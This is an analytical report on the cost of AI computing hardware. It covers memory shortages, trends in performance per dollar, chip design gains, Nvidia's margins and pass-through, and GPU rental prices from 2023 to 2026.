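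The memory shortage will probably last for most of the period that a near-term forecast covers. The market researcher IDC estimated in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028, and other industry sources talk of 2029 or 2030.

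How far prices might then fall depends mostly on margins. If SK hynix's operating margin dropped from 80 to 40 percent with its costs unchanged, its prices would fall by two-thirds. HBM prices might fall by less, since SK hynix describes HBM as less profitable than ordinary DRAM.

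## Why AI chips still give more computation per dollar

Computation has become cheaper even though the cost of a transistor has barely fallen since the 28 nm process. According to Epoch AI, an inflation-adjusted dollar spent on AI chips bought 2.5 times as much peak computing speed in late 2025 as in early 2023. Most of the long-run gain comes from designers getting more arithmetic out of each transistor, and several of their methods give only a one-time gain.

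### Estimates of the trend

In 2022 Epoch AI merged two older datasets into a list of 470 graphics processing units (GPUs) released between 2006 and 2021. Most AI chips descend from GPUs. Epoch AI divided each GPU's peak speed by its price and fitted an exponential curve. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. Among the 26 models that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI suspected that this rate was faster partly because researchers had moved to better chips as their budgets grew, which is not progress in hardware, and settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

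Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 chips that AI developers used, 33 of them with price data. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years. Some chips, such as Google's TPUs, had no purchase price, so Epoch AI estimated one from the rental price, assuming the cloud provider had a 40 percent profit margin.

Both studies measured speed in 32-bit arithmetic, where each number takes up 32 binary digits. AI developers were already moving to formats of 16 bits or fewer, which chips process much faster. In the 2023 data, chips with special circuits for 16-bit arithmetic ran it about eight times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic on average, and the H100 ran it fifteen times as fast. The choice of format can also change which chip is the best buy. An AMD gaming card, the Radeon RX 7900 XTX, gave the most 32-bit arithmetic per dollar, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 performed about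 ten times as many operations per dollar with 4-bit numbers.

In a newer study, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, including Flamm, collected data on 102 Nvidia models released from 2007 to 2025 and found prices for about two-thirds of them. They counted 16-bit arithmetic on each chip's fastest circuits and found that computation per dollar grew 41 percent a year. Epoch AI had put the figure at about 30 percent, partly because it analysed ordinary circuits and matrix units, which are built for AI arithmetic, as separate trends. Combining the two kinds of circuit better reflects what buyers received, but it also smooths out the sudden jump of 2017, when Nvidia introduced matrix units.

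| Chips | Arithmetic | Growth in performance per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% a year | 2.5 years |
| 26 of these used in AI research | 32-bit | 40% a year | 2.1 years |
| 33 AI chips, 2010–2023 | 32-bit | 39% a year | 2.1 years |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% a year | 2.0 years |
| 24 AI chips, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | All formats, adjusted for width | 49% a year | 1.7 years |

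Over ten years, an increase of 33 percent a year compounds to a factor of 17, and an increase of 49 percent a year to a factor of 54.

Some quoted growth rates are much higher. Nvidia has presented a thousandfold gain in chip speed over eight years as "Huang's law", after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The gain is measured from the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second, to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second if half the numbers are zeros that it can skip. That is growth of 138 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that it can't continue, because the numbers can't keep getting shorter.

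### What buyers got between 2023 and 2025

The 49 percent in the table comes from an estimate that Epoch AI published in August 2026. For each quarter, it added up the performance of all the AI chips sold and divided the total by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = Σ (operations per second × bit width × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Multiplying by bit width puts all number formats on one scale, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores the same as one that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The result is an average weighted by spending, so a cheap and efficient chip that hardly anyone buys has little effect on it.

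Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for growth in performance per dollar runs from 36 to 66 percent a year. Until mid-2024, performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched from the H100 to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI assumes one fixed price for most chips, so nearly all the growth in its series comes from buyers replacing one model with another. In the last quarter of 2025, when Nvidia's newest chip, the GB300, already accounted for more than half of spending, average performance per dollar rose by only about 2 percent. A trend line fitted to these three years therefore reflects little more than a single change of chip generation.

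Epoch AI lists several other weaknesses in its analysis. It uses the peak speeds on specification sheets, while real training runs typically reach 20 to 70 percent of the peak, according to Epoch's 2023 study. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which is less than an outside customer would pay. Partly for this reason, Google's TPU v6e appears to give 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. The lower prices raise the average performance per dollar but don't explain its growth, since repeating the fit with only Nvidia's A100, H100/H200, GB200 and GB300 gives growth of 51 percent a year.

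The treatment of 4-bit arithmetic matters more. On most chips, halving the width of the numbers doubles the speed, so the score doesn't depend on the format. But the GB300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its 4-bit score is 50 percent higher than its 8-bit score. Epoch AI evidently used the 4-bit score, because the 8-bit score is too low to match its published comparison with the P100.

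With the GB300's 8-bit score, the same fit to the quarterly figures gives growth of 40 percent a year instead of 49. At 8 bits, the GB300 delivers about 12 percent less performance per dollar than the GB200 it replaced. For a developer who trains models in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, 40 percent is the better estimate, and it agrees with what Del Sozzo and colleagues found over a much longer period.

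### From the P100 to the GB300

In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 did in 2016. By Epoch AI's measure, it has roughly 200 times the performance, so it gives about 37 times the performance per dollar.

Transistor counts show how much of this came from cheaper transistors. According to Nvidia's specifications, the P100 has 15.3 billion transistors and the GB300 has 208 billion on its two dies, or 13.6 times as many. The gain then splits into two factors:

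performance per dollar = (transistors ÷ price) × (performance ÷ transistors)

(13.6 ÷ 5.5) × (200 ÷ 13.6) ≈ 2.5 × 14.7 ≈ 36

Transistors per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 in nine years, or about 11 percent a year. Performance per transistor rose by a factor of almost 15.

Inflation and Blackwell's denser layout explain most of the factor of 2.5, which may look high for a period in which transistors supposedly stopped getting cheaper. Based on estimated wafer prices, the silicon for one transistor cost about half as much in 2025 as in 2016, in constant dollars. The small remaining difference could come from anything else in the price of a chip, including the seller's margin.

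Performance per transistor did not rise steadily. Here are the speeds of Nvidia's main AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic, without the trick of skipping zeros:

| Chip | Year | Trillion 16-bit operations per second | Transistors (billion) | Speed per billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 19 | 15.3 | 1.2 |
| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 21.1 | 5.9 |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 54.2 | 5.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 990 | 80 | 12.4 |
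| GB300 | 2025 | 2,500 | 208 | 12.0 |

Speed per transistor rose almost fivefold with the V100 and doubled with the H100, but it did not rise between those two chips and has not risen since. From the P100 to the GB300 it grew by a factor of nearly ten, and the GB300's unusually high 4-bit speed accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5 in Epoch AI's measure. Since 2022, therefore, 16-bit arithmetic has become cheaper only because buyers get more transistors per dollar.

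(The factor of 17 that Epoch AI gives for the H100's advantage over the P100 in computation per dollar seems to compare shorter numbers on the H100 with longer ones on the P100. In 16-bit arithmetic on both chips, and at the same release prices, the advantage is about nine.)

### Matrix units

The jump in 2017 came from matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Before multiplying two numbers, a processor has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, puts the energy for this preparation at 30 picojoules. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a third takes 1.5 picojoules, a twentieth as much.

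A matrix unit does the preparation once for a whole block of numbers. Nvidia's original version multiplied two four-by-four matrices and added another in a single step, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. With instructions of this kind, the overhead falls from 2,000 percent of the useful energy to 22 percent, and the total energy for each multiplication falls by a factor of:

(1 + 20) ÷ (1 + 0.22) ≈ 17

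These figures are for an old 45 nm process, but the ratios explain why the change was so large. Circuits that handle instructions also take up silicon, so a chip that needs fewer of these circuits has more room for ones that do arithmetic.

Nvidia also took space away from circuits that AI developers don't need. Scientists who simulate the weather or nuclear reactions often want 64-bit numbers, and the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips rose until the H100 and has fallen since. By 2025 AMD's top chip was 63 times as fast in 64-bit arithmetic as Nvidia's B300, which uses the same processor as the GB300. Del Sozzo and colleagues therefore insist on pooling all the circuits in one trend, because the different kinds have to share the same silicon. AI companies do gain from the change, but Nvidia has little 64-bit circuitry left to remove.

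### Shorter numbers

A multiplier circuit has to combine every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so a circuit for short numbers is much smaller than one for long numbers. In Dally's figures for a 45 nm process, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier covers 7,700 square micrometres and a 16-bit one covers 1,640. Halving the length of the numbers should therefore allow more than twice as many multipliers in the same area. But wires and memory shrink only in proportion to the number of digits, and in practice the speed roughly doubles.

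From 16 bits on the P100 to 4 bits on the GB300, the numbers became four times shorter. Epoch AI's adjustment for bit width removes this gain. A buyer who counts operations and doesn't care how long the numbers are gets 800 times as many from the GB300 as from the P100, or about 145 times as many per dollar:

| Source of the gain, P100 to GB300 | Factor |
|---|---|
| More transistors per dollar | 2.5 |
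| More 16-bit operations per transistor | 9.7 |
| Extra emphasis on 4-bit arithmetic | 1.5 |
| Numbers a quarter as long | 4 |
| Operations per dollar | about 145 |

In Nvidia's own accounts, which start earlier, shorter numbers explain more of the improvement. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) compared the K20X of 2012 with the B200 and found that a single chip had become 5,000 times as fast at running trained models. Dally attributed a factor of 32 to shorter numbers, 12.5 to more complex instructions such as those for matrices, 3 to better manufacturing processes, 2 to skipping zeros and 2 to larger dies. These factors multiply to 4,800.

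By this account, 12 years of progress in chip manufacturing contributed a factor of just 3, which is probably too low. The B200 has 208 billion transistors, 29 times as many as the K20X's 7.1 billion, and Dally's factors for manufacturing and die size account for only a factor of 6. Nvidia used many of the other transistors to build the matrix units whose gains Dally lists under instructions. Because design and manufacturing depend on each other here, no breakdown can separate their contributions cleanly.

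A forecast of cost should leave out the factor of 2 for larger dies, since twice as much silicon costs at least twice as much. It should also leave out the gain from joining two dies in one package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell. This doubles the speed of what Nvidia sells as one chip, but it also doubles the silicon and makes packaging harder. Packaging, including the parts lost during it, accounts for about a third of the B200's production cost.

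### How much further each source can go

Matrix instructions have already produced nearly all the energy savings they can. Their overhead is down to 22 percent of the useful energy, so removing the rest would reduce total energy use by at most 18 percent. For 8-bit integers, the overhead is 16 percent, and removing it would save at most 14 percent.

Chips also have little left to gain from shorter numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values and a 2-bit number only 4. Chips get acceptable results from 4 bits by splitting the numbers into small groups and storing a separate scaling factor for each group, so that the 16 values cover the range the group needs. Dally's designs use groups of 16 to 64 numbers. In its November 2026 overview, Epoch AI judged that most of the easy gains from shorter numbers were gone by 2025, with little or no further gain possible below 4 bits. Going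 from 32 bits to 4 doubled the speed three times, and 2-bit arithmetic, even if it worked, would double it only once more.

For training, however, much of the gain from 4-bit arithmetic is still to come, because developers have so far used it mainly to run finished models. Training makes a very large number of tiny corrections, so it is more sensitive to rounding errors. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with most of the matrix arithmetic in 8 bits. In 2025 Nvidia researchers trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, and it did about as well as a version trained in 8 bits. They had to keep some layers in a longer format, and one medium-sized model is not enough to show whether the largest ones would train as well. If they did, a company could get up to three times as many operations from the GB300s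 it already owns. A forecast of training costs could reasonably include this as a one-time gain.

Designers could also keep numbers at 4 bits and choose a better format. Rounding to an ordinary 4-bit whole number can cause an error of up to 33 percent. Dally's slides show that this worst case falls to 13 percent with a floating-point format and to 9 percent with a logarithmic one, which stores the logarithm of each number. The logarithmic format also makes multiplication easier, because the chip only has to add the logarithms, but adding the numbers themselves becomes the harder operation.

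Nvidia's chips since the A100 can double their peak speed by skipping zeros, but only if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Developers have to prune their models to fit this pattern, so Epoch AI leaves the gain out of its estimates. When Del Sozzo and colleagues include it, they find that 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 50 percent a year instead of 41 percent.

Transistors will eventually stop shrinking. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022) modelled how this would limit GPU speed. It fitted the 32-bit speed of 1,948 GPUs to their transistor size and number of cores, and assumed that transistors could not shrink below a limit somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nm. The model predicted that GPUs would stop getting faster between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second.

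AMD's MI325X reached 1.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's hardware data, which is already within the range where the model predicts progress will end. Progress could still continue past that range, because the model leaves out circuit stacking and matrix units, which do nearly all the computation in training. It also treats the names of manufacturing processes as measures of transistor size, which they no longer are. According to a 2021 estimate that Epoch AI cites, engineers could still increase transistor density by 20 to 100 times, with the higher figure depending on stacking. But wafer prices have lately risen about as fast as density.

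### The memory bottleneck

A chip can reach its peak speed only if its memory supplies numbers fast enough. The P100 reads 0.73 trillion bytes a second from its memory and can perform about 26 operations on 16-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte. The B200 reads 8 trillion bytes a second and can perform about 310. If a program performs fewer operations per byte than the chip can, part of the chip is idle.

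Del Sozzo and colleagues find that memory capacity per dollar grew by 9 percent a year and memory bandwidth per dollar, the speed of reading and writing, by 8 percent, compared with 41 percent for 16-bit arithmetic. The cost of a task limited entirely by bandwidth would therefore have only about halved in a decade. Memory limits the training of large models less than it limits running them, because training reuses each number many times. Shorter numbers help here too, since they take up less memory and bandwidth.

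### The case for continued gains

Actual performance can improve faster than peak performance. Dally's 2023 slides show that better software alone made A100s up to 2.5 times as fast on standard training tests within two and a half years. The H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had been in its earliest results. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, though these totals don't directly measure cost. Training has limited room for such gains, because a run that already reaches 40 percent of peak speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast on the same chips.

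Chip designers have also found a new source of speed each time an old one ran out. When clock speeds stalled in the 2000s, they added cores, then matrix units, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. A 2016 forecast based only on the remaining gains known at the time would have missed most of the progress that followed. Dally expects another factor of ten in efficiency from better number formats, more skipping of zeros and less movement of data. A small 5 nm test chip from Nvidia gives this some support. Using 4-bit numbers and a very low voltage, it performed 96 trillion operations per second per watt, against 9 trillion for the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. A chip running at such a low voltage is slow for its size, though, so it could save a lot of energy without saving much silicon.

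If performance per dollar keeps growing by 40 percent a year, it will rise 29-fold in ten years. Transistors per dollar would contribute a factor of 2.7 if they rose as fast as they did between the P100 and the GB300. Better design would then have to contribute a factor of nearly 11, slightly more than the tenfold gain Dally expects. If transistors per dollar stayed flat, as recent wafer prices suggest, a tenfold gain from design would raise performance per dollar by 26 percent a year.

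## From production cost to purchase and rental prices

Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000, or five to six times as much, which gives Nvidia a gross margin of around 80 percent. Nvidia spends part of that margin on chip designers, software and sales staff, and the rest is profit.

Nvidia's company-wide gross margin has been about 73 percent. Epoch AI expects the actual margin on Blackwell to be below 80 percent too, because Nvidia mostly sells the chips in servers and racks whose other components probably earn lower margins. For example, a chip that costs $6,400 and sells for $35,000 has a margin of 82 percent. If the other parts sold with it cost $5,000 and sell for $7,500 (both invented figures), the margin on the whole package is 73 percent, even though Nvidia's gross profit per chip rises from $28,600 to $31,100.

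Anyone who wants to run the chip also needs a server. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* gives median advertised prices of $40,555 per chip for new H100 servers and $68,035 for B300 servers. Epoch AI's price for the H100 alone was $26,000 in 2025, so the rest of the server seems to add about 50% to the price of the chip. Advertised prices vary a lot, with offers for an eight-chip B300 server ranging from $400,000 to $682,000.

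### Companies that design their own chips

Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, and their manufacturing partners typically earn a lower margin than Nvidia does. This helps explain why, in Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 1.9 times as much.

To match the TPU, Nvidia would have to cut the price of the GB300 by 60 percent. If its gross margin on the GB300 is 80 percent, as on the B200, it could do that and still have a margin of 50 percent. Nvidia's margin could therefore explain the whole gap, even if the TPU is no cheaper to make.

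The comparison somewhat understates Google's and Amazon's costs, because the procurement price excludes the design work they also pay for. Both companies also add a margin when they rent the chips to customers. A forecast for Google's own training runs can start from something close to production cost, but a forecast for a company that buys or rents chips has to include the supplier's profit.

### How much of a cost change reaches the buyer

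Economists call the part of a cost change that ends up in the price pass-through:

pass-through = change in price ÷ change in cost

If many sellers compete and all can expand at the same cost, the price stays close to cost and pass-through is 100 percent. With a single powerful seller, pass-through depends on how buyers react to higher prices. If each extra dollar on the price loses the same number of sales, the most profitable price is halfway between the seller's cost and the price at which nobody would buy, so the seller passes on half of any cost increase. If each extra percent on the price loses the same percentage of sales, the most profitable price is a fixed multiple of cost, so a seller who charges six times its cost raises the price by six dollars for each extra dollar of cost.

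In a shortage, a higher production cost may not raise the price of chips at all. The seller can't make more chips and already charges as much as buyers will pay, so the higher cost reduces its margin.

At TrendForce's memory prices for 2026 and 2027, the cost of making a B200 would rise from about $6,000 to $9,900. Starting from a selling price of $35,000, this could mean almost anything for the buyer:

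| How the seller sets the price | Pass-through | New price |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage, price already at the most buyers will pay | 0% | $35,000 |
| One seller, each extra dollar loses the same number of sales | 50% | $36,950 |
| Full pass-through, as under competition | 100% | $38,900 |
| One seller, fixed multiple of cost | 583% | $57,750 |

Changes in the cost of silicon matter much less in most of these cases. If TSMC halved the price of the B200's logic dies and Nvidia passed the full saving on to buyers, the chip's price would fall by less than 2 percent.

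Pass-through can exceed 100 percent. When memory prices jumped in early 2026, server makers raised the prices of AI servers by much more than the cost of the components had risen, according to *The Great GPU Shortage*, an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The higher prices raised rents directly, and they also led some cloud companies to delay or abandon new clusters, which pushed rents up further by reducing the number of chips for rent.

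### What an hour of computing costs

The owner of a chip has to recover its price, with interest, and pay to run it. A cost-based rental price is:

cost per hour = (purchase price × (interest rate + depreciation rate) + power + building + operations) ÷ hours rented per year

Take a B300 at the median server price of $68,035. CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips, pays 7 percent interest on nearly all its debt, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*. Writing off the server over five years adds 20 percent. SemiAnalysis counts about 24,000 GB300 chips, which use the same processor, to 50 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about $1,800 a year. Assume another $4,000 a year for the building and $2,000 for staff and repairs, and customers who rent the chip 80 percent of the time:

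($68,035 × 0.27 + $1,800 + $4,000 + $2,000) ÷ 7,008 hours ≈ $3.73 per hour

(This slightly overstates the interest, because the owner pays off the debt over time. A level loan payment would be 24.4 percent of the price a year instead of 27.)

| Change to the example | Cost per hour |
|---|---|
| None | $3.73 |
| Server at the lowest advertised price, $50,000 per chip | $3.04 |
| Interest at 15% | $4.51 |
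| Customers for 60% of the hours | $4.98 |
| Write-off over three years | $5.03 |
| The last three changes together | $7.74 |

The financing assumptions matter more than electricity, which adds only 26 cents, and they are also uncertain. Rike and Buchanan report that investors now want returns of 15 to 16 percent on CoreWeave's newer bonds, about twice what the company pays on most of its existing debt.

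In late November 2026 a B300 rented for $10.87 an hour, nearly three times the example's cost and well above the worst case. An owner who rented out a server's GPUs at that price 80 percent of the time would recover the server's cost in about a year, before interest. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) ("Key AI indicator not yet flashing red") similarly estimates that cloud companies recover the cost of a B200 in about nine months.

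### Short and long contracts

Few large customers pay such prices for long. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what companies earn per megawatt of AI chips under contracts of different lengths. At SemiAnalysis' 480 GB300 chips per megawatt, the amounts convert roughly to prices per chip-hour:

| Commitment | Revenue per megawatt per year | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million | $9.50 |
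| 90 days' notice after an initial period (SpaceX, estimated by HSBC) | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| Three years (IREN) | over $20 million | over $4.80 |
| Five years (several companies) | $9.7–18.7 million | $2.30–4.40 |
| For comparison: construction cost spread over five years | $8.6–11.4 million | $2.00–2.70 |

The contracts cover different chips and services, so the last column is only a guide. Customers who commit for five years pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price. In the cheapest contracts, the five-year price is barely more than construction cost.

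Over several years, cost sets a floor on prices, because nobody will finance a new data centre that is not expected to pay for itself. Over a few months, the number of chips is nearly fixed, so the price rises until enough customers drop out, regardless of what the chips cost to make.

In a glut, rents can stay below the full-cost floor until demand catches up or the old chips wear out. Owners who have already paid for their chips are better off accepting any rent above the running cost, about $1.11 an hour in the B300 example, than leaving them idle.

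### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

The longest public price record is for the H100. Each month, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year contracts and publishes the range between the 25th and 75th percentiles of prices. It also publishes a composite index that combines the survey with prices from cloud companies and marketplaces (SemiAnalysis, *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*).

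| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
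| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | |

The middle of the one-year rental price range fell from $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, or about 21 percent a year. The purchase price fell much less, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 according to Epoch AI, or 13 percent in total.

By October 2025, the rent was probably too low to cover the cost of a new H100. The formula gives a break-even rent of about $1.92 an hour, assuming a $40,555 server, three-quarters of the B300's running costs and a customer who pays for every hour.

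The price then rose 38 percent in five months, reaching $2.35 by March 2026 and returning to its level of spring 2024. SemiAnalysis reports that most people in the market had expected it to fall because the newer Blackwell chips would make the H100 obsolete. Some customers renewed contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

The increase of 65 cents an hour brings in about $5,700 more a year for an owner whose chip is always rented. A $26,000 chip written off over five years loses $5,200 in book value a year. For owners free to sign new contracts, the shortage therefore raised annual income by more than the annual depreciation. The comparison also shows a weakness of the rental formula, because its depreciation rate is a guess about future rents.

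### Why rental indices disagree

The composite index missed the turn, staying at about $2.80 throughout. It gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies, and posted prices often move only after contract prices do. Providers of on-demand chips, which customers can rent without a commitment, usually keep their price fixed for long periods and let the number of idle chips vary. SemiAnalysis lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026, so their posted prices from then on are weak evidence of the market price, because nobody could rent at them.

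Other indices measure different things. Ornn, a data firm, builds its index only from completed transactions, according to Chowdhry's *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts* (2026). The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* describes two planned futures contracts at the exchange operator CME that are based on Silicon Data's indices. Bloomberg distributes SemiAnalysis' composite for the H100, so an H100 price from a Bloomberg screen may come from SemiAnalysis.

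Prices for the same chip in the same month can differ widely depending on how they are measured. In mid-October 2026, completed H100 rentals at neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) warns against treating the gap as a discount, because the two samples cover different providers and dates. Nebius, a large neocloud, charged $4.50 an hour on demand that month.

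Part of the spread depends on the seller and the length of the commitment. *Hyperscalers List GPUs at Nearly 2× the GPU-Cloud Price, Fluence Research Finds* (NewsBTC, 2026), a press release about research by the computing company Fluence, reports that the largest cloud companies advertise chips at nearly twice the price that specialised cloud companies do. It also reports that a three-year commitment cuts the median price by 48 percent.

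Mixing sources can therefore produce a misleading trend. Scott (2026) reports in *Nebius (NASDAQ* that Nebius' H100 rental price rose 53 percent between May and October 2026, from $2.95 to $4.50. Comparing that $4.50 with SemiAnalysis' $1.70 for October 2025 would instead give a rise of 165 percent in a year. Price changes are meaningful only within one index or one company's price list.

### The rise of 2026

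By late October 2026, rents had reportedly risen since January by about 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100. These percentages need support from a price index, and Ornn's readings make at least the H200 figure believable. FutureSearch's *January 2027* gives Ornn's H200 price as $3.47 to $3.78 in mid-June, and the price peaked at almost $7.80 in November. If the price in late October was close to that peak, a 160 percent rise implies a January price of about $3.00. SemiAnalysis' one-year H100 price had already risen 35 percent between January and April.

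*The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026) reports that Ornn's price index rose 20 percent between March and September even for the A100, a chip from 2020. Over the same period, providers listed 13 percent more A100s and the share being rented rose from 74 to 90 percent, so customers rented about 37 percent more of them at a higher price. Ornn suspects that freely available AI models, which run well on old chips, contributed to this, but does not claim to have shown it.

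Production cost also explained little of the difference in rental prices between chips. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but 61 GB more memory, which at $15 per gigabyte costs about $900, or a few cents per hour over the chip's life. In late November the H200 rented for $6.88 an hour and the H100 for $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name its index.

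The B300, which is one design generation newer than the H100, rented for $10.85 in the same readings. It is only 2.5 times as fast, so the H100 was about 30 percent cheaper per 16-bit operation at peak speed. This agrees with SemiAnalysis' remark in the spring that H100s could be the best value for training, although the largest models ran best on the newest systems.

Rents fell back in November. SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* ("SpaceX reportedly cuts Blackwell rents by up to about 35 percent and relets H200s returned by Anthropic at a low price"), gives Ornn's readings and how far each was below its peak. The peaks below follow from those two numbers:

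| Chip | Peak | Late November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | about $14.30 (mid-October) | $10.87 | −24% |
| B200 | about $9.95 (November 8) | $9.07 | −9% |
| H200 | about $7.80 (November 11) | $6.53 | −16% |

SpaceX, which rents chips to Anthropic and Google, cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. The new price is about what its large customers already paid, so small customers no longer pay extra for scarcity. Anthropic decided not to renew a lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX is offering from early 2027 at about $5 an hour. These details all come from a SemiAnalysis report to clients, so the many news stories about them are not independent evidence.

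SpaceX had its own reasons to cut prices early. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that either side can end SpaceX's contracts on 90 days' notice and that many new chips will arrive in 2027. Elon Musk replied that only deployments of up to roughly 5,000 chips were getting cheaper. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him saying that some tightly connected clusters cost more and that SpaceX's average price was rising. If so, the cut is weak evidence about the price of training compute, since large training runs need tightly connected clusters.

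There are other signs of weaker demand. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers, and brokers told the outlet that some AI startups were quietly trying to sublet servers (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Still, Ornn's price for the B200 was $8.92 in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. The recent fall in prices has so far undone only a small part of the year's rise.

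Cheaper AI services don't imply cheaper chips either, so a forecaster can't use the price of one as a stand-in for the price of the other. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents and the prices AI companies charge per token moved in opposite directions in 2026. Parekh cites a fall of 49 percent in Anthropic's token prices since late August, while B200 rents rose 48 percent.

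### Is scarcity only temporary?

The H100's history partly supports the view that the 2026 prices reflect a temporary shortage and that the earlier downward trend will resume. Chips were also scarce in 2023, and as supply grew, the one-year price fell by more than a fifth within about a year and by 44 percent by October 2025.

But extending that trend from October 2025 would have produced a forecast 37 percent too low after only six months. Had the one-year price kept falling by 21 percent a year, it would have been about $1.51 in April 2026. The actual price was $2.40.

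H100 rents fell in 2023–2025 because supply caught up with demand and because better chips made the H100 worth less. Better chips kept appearing in 2026, but rents rose. New chips reduce the value of old ones only if there are enough new ones to meet demand. FutureSearch's June analysis gave newer chips as the main reason to expect lower H200 rents by January 2027, but by November Ornn's H200 price had doubled.

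Ornn's analysts expect the present scarcity to fade. In August they estimated the monthly rent for an H200 on a five-year contract at 44 percent of the rent for a single month. This implies that in the fourth and fifth years the chip will rent for only a third of the one-month price. For the A100, which has already lost most of its value, the five-year rent is 74 percent of the one-month rent. These are estimates, not tradable offers, but they fit the gap between short and long contracts that Cape Fear Advisors found.

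The effect of the shortage therefore depends on when a developer needs the chips and how far ahead it can commit. For a training run several years away, the cost-based formula, using the hardware prices expected by then, is a better starting point than November 2026 rental prices. A developer that needs a large cluster within a few months has to pay the going rate, even if everyone expects it to fall.

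## How fast the supply of AI chips can grow

Rents for AI chips fall when enough new chips arrive, and making those chips takes fab capacity that someone paid for years earlier. Rock's law therefore matters more for how fast supply can grow than for the cost of a chip. A company can't buy a fab in small pieces or finish it quickly, and it can't recover much of the money if buyers disappear, because the machines have little use except making chips. As fabs get more expensive, fewer companies can afford that risk.

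### Lead times

C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in January that a new fab takes two to three years to build (*Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, 2026). He therefore expected TSMC's planned 2026 spending to add almost nothing to supply that year and only "a little bit" in 2027, with results in 2028 and 2029. In April, he said that a new fab takes another one to two years to ramp up to full output (*Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

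| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume | 5–7 years |
| Build a fab for an existing process | 2–3 years |
| Bring the finished fab to full output | 1–2 more years |
| Get new packaging machines | at least 7–9 months |
| Turn finished wafers into finished AI chips | about 10 weeks |

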